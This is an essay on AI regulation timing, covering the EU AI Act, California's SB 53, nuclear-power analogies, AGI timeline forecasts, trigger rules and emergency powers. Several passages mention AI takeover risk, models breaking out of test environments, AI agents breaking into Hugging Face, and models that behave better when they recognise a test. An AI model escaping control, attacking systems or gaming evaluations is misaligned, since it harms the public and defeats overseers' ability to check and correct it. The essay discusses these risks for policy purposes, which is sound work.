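The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act assumed that each AI system had a purpose, such as sorting job applications, and that officials could rank purposes by risk. ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme because it had no single purpose. Lawmakers fixed this before the Act passed by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, but the argument over it nearly made the negotiations fail in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models.

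The slow procedure left time for that repair. If the Act had moved as fast as California's SB 53, it would have applied from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. But passing the law quickly and then repairing it quickly might have been faster still. If the repair had taken eight months, as the 2026 amendments did, a proposal from December 2022 would have become law in August 2023, a year before the real Act entered into force. This estimate is optimistic, because adding duties for powerful companies is harder than postponing them.

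China's regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic images, sound and text, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The regulator assumed that the main danger was deception, and required providers to label synthetic content. When chatbots raised many more questions, it wrote a second set of rules, which took effect the following August, less than nine months after it issued the first. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats this as a striking case of a rule becoming obsolete. That seems too harsh, because the first rules remained in force and the second set relied on their labelling requirements. The regulator could respond this quickly partly because it could write new rules without a parliament, which also meant less public debate about them.

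Lawmakers who set compute thresholds assumed that a model's abilities depend mainly on the size of its training run. Reasoning models weakened that link from late 2024, so a model below the threshold can now outperform one above it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this could undermine the EU and American thresholds just as the laws took effect. Governor Newsom had earlier asked in his veto message (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*) whether a law should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on its actual risks.

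Lawmakers have partly fixed this. SB 53 counts the computing power used to refine a model after its first training, and the European Commission can apply the strictest duties to a model below the threshold. Neither SB 53 nor the EU law counts the computing power a model uses to answer. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its threshold from 2027, so Leicht's complaint that it would have missed the current frontier applies mainly to the first years. The thresholds still have some use because companies continue to carry out very large training runs, although efficiency gains also weaken them. With these fixes, officials must examine more models individually and need the staff to do it.

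Ball's alternative, a threshold based on research spending, would still work if training methods changed. He told Wiblin that companies already record this spending carefully because it reduces their tax, which also gives them a reason to overstate it. But the threshold could miss a company that reached the frontier while spending little on research.

Congress passed the US Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 because record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of copies. The Act made manufacturers pay a royalty on digital recorders and blank media, and build in a system that blocked second-generation copies. Congress assumed that people would copy music on machines made for the purpose, but within a few years they were using ordinary computers and MP3 files. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not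 a recorder under the Act, largely because it took its music from a computer. Congress never extended the Act to computers, and the record industry turned to lawsuits, first against companies such as Napster and then against about 35,000 individuals. The Act is still in force, but few people own the machines it covers.

In these cases, a narrow definition did more damage than an early date. The rules that worked best over time were those an official could update. Flexible wording has a drawback too. *Radical Optionality*, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 456*, proposes that the law set a goal and companies choose how to meet it. Companies may then disagree with everyone else about what they promised, as the dispute over OpenAI's safety framework showed.

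### Nuclear power

Critics of early AI regulation often point to nuclear power. American electricity companies ordered many reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, then cancelled more than 100 and ordered almost none for decades. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), calculated that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, after adjusting for inflation. Regulators changed requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

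The loss probably included lives as well as money, because coal and gas power stations supplied much of the electricity that more reactors would have generated. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide.

Regulation was only part of the cause, however. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020, *Joule*) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs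 fell over several decades in South Korea, where builders repeated standard designs, although other researchers have questioned the industry's cost figures.

Many of the expensive nuclear rules came late. Regulators tightened requirements after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when many reactors were already under construction. Stable rules from the beginning might have cost less. The comparison with nuclear power fits some AI rules better than others. A company trains a new model within months, so it can adapt its testing to a new rule with the next model. Data centres are more like reactors, so governments should settle requirements for physical security or chip monitoring before construction if they can.

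### Weak rules as a step or a substitute

If strong rules are premature, a government can begin with weak ones. Weak rules may prepare for stronger ones by revealing accidents, giving officials experience and making regulation seem normal. But they may also use up the time of campaigners and lawmakers, or give politicians an excuse to do nothing more. Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. In a 1983 review of these experiments, Beaman and colleagues found at best a weak effect, and some results went the other way. Legislatures are very different from volunteers in an experiment, so what legislatures have done after passing weak rules is more useful evidence.

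Rules have mostly grown stronger since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He then commissioned an expert report that recommended mostly the same policies but barely discussed legal liability, according to Transformer. SB 53 then required disclosure, but not audits or a shutdown ability. Within a year, Illinois had added audits to the same framework. The federal draft of June 2026 went further by asking auditors to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In November, Newsom's advisers recommended the emergency shutdown power that his veto had helped to block.

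The Hugging Face attack explains only some of this, because Illinois's legislature passed its bill and the federal draft appeared before the attack in July. Lawmakers may have been reacting to Mythos, which had alarmed Washington in April. Still, they did not have to invent definitions or reporting procedures, because SB 53 already contained them.

There is also evidence of the opposite effect. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the vetoed bill, a spokesperson replied that he had signed SB 53 and that it was designed to be updated. But a state official had already told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to extend SB 53's safeguards to models still in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.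 The state had not done so by early December, more than four months after the attack became public.

Companies can also shape the next rule. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* notes that the developers whose practices caused the summer's incidents wrote much of the response, and that large companies can afford audits and compliance teams more easily than small competitors. Defending the company's leaked AEGIS draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that Congress should override state law only with "a very strong federal standard". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the draft was not such a standard, and that circulating it could set the starting point for negotiations.

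Preemption is the clearest way for a weak rule to replace a strong one. If Congress had passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, states could not have continued the progression that led from California's disclosure rules to Illinois's audits. A distant start date can have a similar effect. If California had kept its plan to require audits from 2030, lawmakers might have been reluctant to require them sooner.

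In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin recommends that Congress start with popular measures, some of which he thinks could win 70 to 90 Senate votes. His examples include protecting model weights from theft and tightening export controls, and he sees signs of broad support for whistleblower protection and incident reports to Congress. None of these requires states to give up their own laws, so passing them first would leave room for stricter rules, as long as Congress did not trade away state powers to get them.

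## Matching the strength of rules to AI timelines

If Congress starts with popular measures, the stricter ones will come later, and dangerous AI may arrive before them. Forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive range from a few months to several decades from now.

### How soon forecasters expect dangerous AI

In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano gave one of the shortest timelines, saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He said no quantitative model could give a probability, so any figure was an opinion. His own was that the odds would be about even if developers built AI in the quickest and easiest way, but he hopes they will be much lower because he does not expect developers to go that fast. In September he had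 put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo.

Another of Christiano's estimates is more useful for deciding when a rule must be ready. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), summed it up as a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there could be AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. A rule about building such a system has to be in effect before the system exists, even though the system might never try to overthrow the government.

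Christiano relies partly on the example of mathematics, where he argued that AI had brought more advances in October than in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thinks AI research could advance in the same way, because it resembles mathematics and companies are investing heavily in automating it. But AI research is messier and needs more computing power, so the comparison only suggests what might happen.

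The AI Futures Project reached a similar date by extrapolating trends. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would then do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

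Their methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled influenced them most. Several of the methods depend on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with data from many companies.

Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

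To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a system must be on sale, outperform a top professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A model that could shut down a power grid but was bad at tax law would not count. Lawmakers who read "2050" as the date of the first dangerous model would therefore misread the experts' forecast.

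The wording of a survey question can change forecasts of AI timelines by decades. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group, asked 1,580 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, states that they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The group could not fully explain the 56-year gap. It also thinks its sample contained too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less.

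Some dangers may come well before AGI. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if developers and governments carried on as usual. A large cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone.

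Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that AI does much better on tasks whose success is easy to check than on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can double the speed of research that people still direct, but it makes the step from there to research without people less certain.

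Researchers are divided along similar lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the frontier companies' staff. The academics may know less about the newest systems, and the companies' staff may overestimate their own work.

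### How well the forecasts have done

Most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

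Similarly, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an existing model.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd notes that most rightly expected no large effects on national income or employment by now, as Kapoor and colleagues' view would also suggest. The two forecasting records matter for different rules. A rule about AI in hiring can wait until employers adopt the technology, which takes years, but a rule about models breaking out of their developer's test environment can't wait for adoption, because a breakout can happen before any customer uses the model.

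The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier within a year. Its April 2025 scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027. At the end of December, the group moved this to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

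In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings now imply. If Congress had passed a strict law in 2025 because of the 2027 scenario, the law would have looked premature in January 2026 and far-sighted by November.

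### The chance that a rule comes too late

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of forecast matters. Suppose a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived yet, and that there is an even chance of it arriving within *m* years. After *m* years, the chance that it has still not arrived is one half. After 2*m* years it is one quarter, and after *T* years it is 2^(−T/m). If a government starts today on a rule that takes *T* years to work, the chance that the danger comes first is

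1 − 2^(−T/m)

The table uses four values of *m*. The first, 1.7 years, follows from a one-in-three chance within a year. The last is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's date for AGI.

| Time until the rule works | Example | *m* = 1.7 years | *m* = 3 years | *m* = 10 years | *m* = 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 days | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | 4% | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
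| 1 year | California's SB 53 | 33% | 21% | 7% | 3% |
| 1.5 years | A fairly quick federal law | 46% | 29% | 10% | 4% |
| 5.3 years | The EU's rules for general-purpose models | 88% | 71% | 31% | 14% |

A rule made at the EU's pace would probably be late if the median *m* is three years away and in time if it is ten. A federal law that takes 18 months has a reasonable chance of being in time in either case. Waiting a year for better evidence before starting on that law would raise the chance of being late from 29% to 44% if *m* is three, but only from 10% to 16% if it is ten. Lawmakers have to decide whether a year's evidence would improve the law enough to justify the added risk.

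These figures are illustrative and assume that the chance of danger is the same every year. It may instead be low this year and much higher in two years. Christiano's September figures rise slightly, from 4% in the first year to about 6% a year in the next two. If the danger were certain to arrive between two and four years from now, the median would still be three years, but the 18-month law would always be in time and the European one never would.

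The calculation also treats the law and the danger as unconnected. A frightening incident may speed up a legislature, as the spread of stricter proposals after the Hugging Face attack suggests. The law may also affect the danger, since companies could hurry to finish a dangerous model before a rule applies. A rule that comes too late for one danger can still help with the next.

Officials can also go wrong by averaging forecasts before using the formula. Suppose half of a government's advisers think *m* is 1.7 years and the other half think it is 25. If officials use the average, about 13 years, they get a 7% chance that an 18-month law comes too late. If they calculate the chance for each group and then average the results, they get 25%. The second method is correct, because the chance of being late depends mostly on whether the advisers with short timelines are right.

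### Building capacity now and making strict rules later

Winter and Bullock's strategy of "radical optionality" is to avoid strict rules for now and prepare government to make them competently if they become necessary. Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
2. Nobody can predict what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
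3. Their military importance will eventually force governments to oversee them.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

They would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, arguing that a 5% chance of improving the outcome justifies a measure's cost even if there is a 95% chance it will be wasted. Most of their measures cost companies little. They favour regular reports to a federal agency, and point out that an abandoned Biden-era rule would have required only about five companies to send an email every few months. They would protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call in during an emergency, and an agency that can update the legal definition of a frontier model.

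According to Infobae, Christiano has complained that companies hold most of the evidence about how fast AI is improving. Regular reporting would help with this problem.

Preparation shortens the build time but not the time it takes to pass a law. If the median AI timeline is three years, a government that takes 18 months to pass an approval law and then 12 months to train evaluators has a 44% chance of being late. Training the evaluators in advance would reduce that to 29%, and reducing it further would require passing the law earlier.

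Capacity may also go unused, and Winter and Bullock accept that most of the preparation will have been unnecessary if AI progress stalls. The money at stake is modest, since the Great American AI Act would have given the federal testing centre $100 million a year, according to Transformer. The supply of specialists is a bigger constraint, because an expert who joins a government office cannot also work for METR or a company's safety team. The objection is weaker if the office tests models under voluntary agreements, so that its staff are useful before any strict rule exists.

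A second objection is that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously but answer that their measures mostly provide information and staff, which are harder to abuse than a power to ban. They also want Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies. White House supervision would protect companies from an overeager agency, but it would not protect them if the president wanted to overuse the new tools.

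Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that preparation may stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, and METR has found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Someone who accepts the forecasts for 2027 could use Winter and Bullock's reasoning to conclude that the time for strict rules has come.

### Rules with triggers

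A legislature can remove most of the legal lag by passing a strict rule now that takes effect only after a measurable event or test result. For example, a law could say that if a model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid without help, its developer must keep it off the market until the government has approved its safeguards. Winter and Bullock recommend such "if-then commitments" as one way to keep rules flexible.

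So far, companies have made more use than governments of rules that tighten as AI becomes more capable. Anthropic published the first well-known version in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy linked stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

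At least one of these triggers has worked. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone who has basic training make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do this.

Companies have been less consistent in keeping the promises that demand more of them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI added an exception for risky releases by competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. California's SB 53 does not prevent such changes, and it contains no trigger of its own for stopping training. A trigger in a statute would be harder to remove when it became inconvenient.

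Officials could still miss the event that should trigger the rule. Christiano, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks companies probably don't have mature enough risk assessment and governance to notice when things start to go wrong. Models that recognise a test could also behave better during it than afterwards.

Even an accurate trigger can take effect too late. Suppose evaluators test every three months and the rule takes another two months to apply once a model fails. A company could then have a model above the limit for five months before the rule applies, so lawmakers must set the limit at least five months of progress below the level that is actually dangerous. If the pace of progress later doubles, five months will bring as much progress as ten months did when the law passed, and the original five-month margin will be too small.

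A borderline result would cause disputes. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled but would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. If a law imposed a speed limit on any company whose progress had sped up by more than 1.5 times, Anthropic's lawyers could argue, perhaps correctly, that the evidence was inconclusive.

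Lawmakers could settle such cases in advance by following Anthropic's 2025 decision and applying the rule unless a company shows that its model is below the threshold. Officials would then also stop more safe models. Research by Kapoor and colleagues suggests that false alarms are a real possibility, because a trigger based on easily checked tasks might fire long before AI could do open-ended research.

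### Emergency powers passed in advance

A legislature can also authorise an official to act immediately when a danger appears, without specifying the danger in advance. Several bills now before Congress would let an official stop a model this way. Once the law exists, an order takes days, so the chance of acting too late is close to zero if the official learns of the danger in time.

This approach works for dangers that nobody thought to define. It is less useful when the danger builds gradually across several companies, because no single day or model stands out as an emergency, and an official who acted would have to justify restraining a whole industry.

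Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations. They acknowledge that a loss of control or a biological attack would require quick executive action, but they worry that a government might also use the powers for other purposes. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They point out that in a real emergency a government might legitimately want to take the same steps, such as excluding a company from defence supply chains or forcing it to change a model. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in September 2026, so the courts may not be a dependable check.

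One proposal would require governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That could prevent officials from using AI to break the law, but it would not stop an official from shutting down a company's model for political reasons. Prompt court review of each shutdown order would protect better against that.

A time limit on emergency powers is a weaker check if the official who declared the emergency can also extend it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for decades.

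### Strict rules that expire

A legislature that fears it is already late could immediately pass a strict rule that expires after a few years unless renewed. The expiry date limits the harm if the forecast is wrong, and that harm is the main objection to strict rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, even one as important as electricity, drastic measures against superintelligence will make things much worse. They expect AI's main harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

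An expiry date partly answers this objection. If Congress passed a three-year limit on the growth of training runs and the feared systems turned out to be decades away, developers would lose three years of faster growth and then be free to continue. But some effects would outlast the rule. For example, the limit might protect the leading companies from competitors, and those competitors might go out of business before it expired.

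The protection a temporary rule offers also depends on which forecast is right. By the same formula, a three-year rule that starts today has a 50% chance of being in force when the danger arrives if the median is three years away, but only an 8% chance if it is 25 years away. A temporary rule therefore works best for people who expect AI to become dangerous soon, and critics can object that it would burden others without protecting them much.

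The renewal vote is the weak point, because lawmakers can let a rule lapse or make it permanent out of inertia. Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" in 1994 for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. Congress also gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. In neither case did the expiry date ensure that lawmakers looked closely at whether the rule had worked. An AI rule could improve on this by requiring an independent report on the latest forecasts and test results several months before the vote.

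A developer under a three-year cap on training could also keep buying chips and collecting data, then start a very large training run the day after the cap expired. Capabilities might then jump suddenly, which would be harder for evaluators to handle than steady growth. Relaxing the cap gradually, for example by raising it a fixed percentage every quarter, would reduce this risk.

Recent AI legislation has rarely included expiry dates. The draft Great American AI Act had one, but it applied to the freeze on state laws, which restricted state legislatures rather than companies.

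### Five levels of strictness and three timelines

The table combines the delays described in earlier sections with three possible dates for a dangerous capability. "In time" means a government could probably have the measure working before that date, and "start now" covers preparation that would otherwise cause a delay. The entries are estimates and assume legislatures are willing to act.

| Level | Short: around 2029 | Middle: around 2036 | Long: around 2050 |
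|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | In time: the promises of 2026. Start now: companies that have not signed | In time. Can wait: further promises, because laws could replace them | In time. Can wait: further promises |
| Disclosure, reports and audits | In time: disclosure and incident reports. Start now: audits and the training of auditors | In time: all three. Start now: training auditors | In time: all three. Can wait: detailed audit standards |
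| Approval and stopping power | In time: stopping power. Start now: hiring government evaluators, because full approval may come late | In time: both. Start now: research on better tests | In time: both. Can wait: an approval law, until tests improve |
| Pacing | In time: waiting periods and compute caps, if Congress acts in 2027. Probably late: limits on measured capability | In time: limits on capability. Start now: agreeing on how to measure it | Can wait: the limits themselves. Start now: records of how much AI speeds up research |
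| A halt | In time: switching off the largest known sites. Probably late: monitoring that rival countries trust | In time: a halt that rivals can verify. Start now: chip tracking and monitoring equipment | Can wait: the halt. Start now: chip tracking, because chips already sold are hard to find |

If the timeline is short, governments are mostly limited to crude measures that they can introduce quickly. Officials can enforce a waiting period without understanding a model, or switch off a data centre without knowing what it is computing. Better-targeted measures need several years of preparation, so a government that wants them in 2036 has to begin while the case for them is still weak. Chip tracking is on the "start now" list for every timeline except the short one, and even then it would help inspectors find the largest sites. Barnett warns that governments cannot identify the point of no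 return, which is another reason to start tracking chips early.

The harm from planning for the wrong timeline depends heavily on whether that timeline is too long or too short. Suppose a government expects the long timeline, waits five years for better tests, and then takes two and a half years to set up an approval system. The chance that the danger arrives before the system is ready is 19% if the median is 25 years away and 82% if it is three. If the government sets up the system immediately and the danger is 25 years away, it will spend money on evaluators, delay useful products and probably have to replace its tests several times. These harms are easier to reverse than a catastrophe, but the public would bear them every year, and as Collingridge warned, early rules may address the wrong problem.

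Nobody has yet forecast how much any of these rules would reduce the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A government might therefore ask one how a speed limit would affect the chance of a takeover. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.
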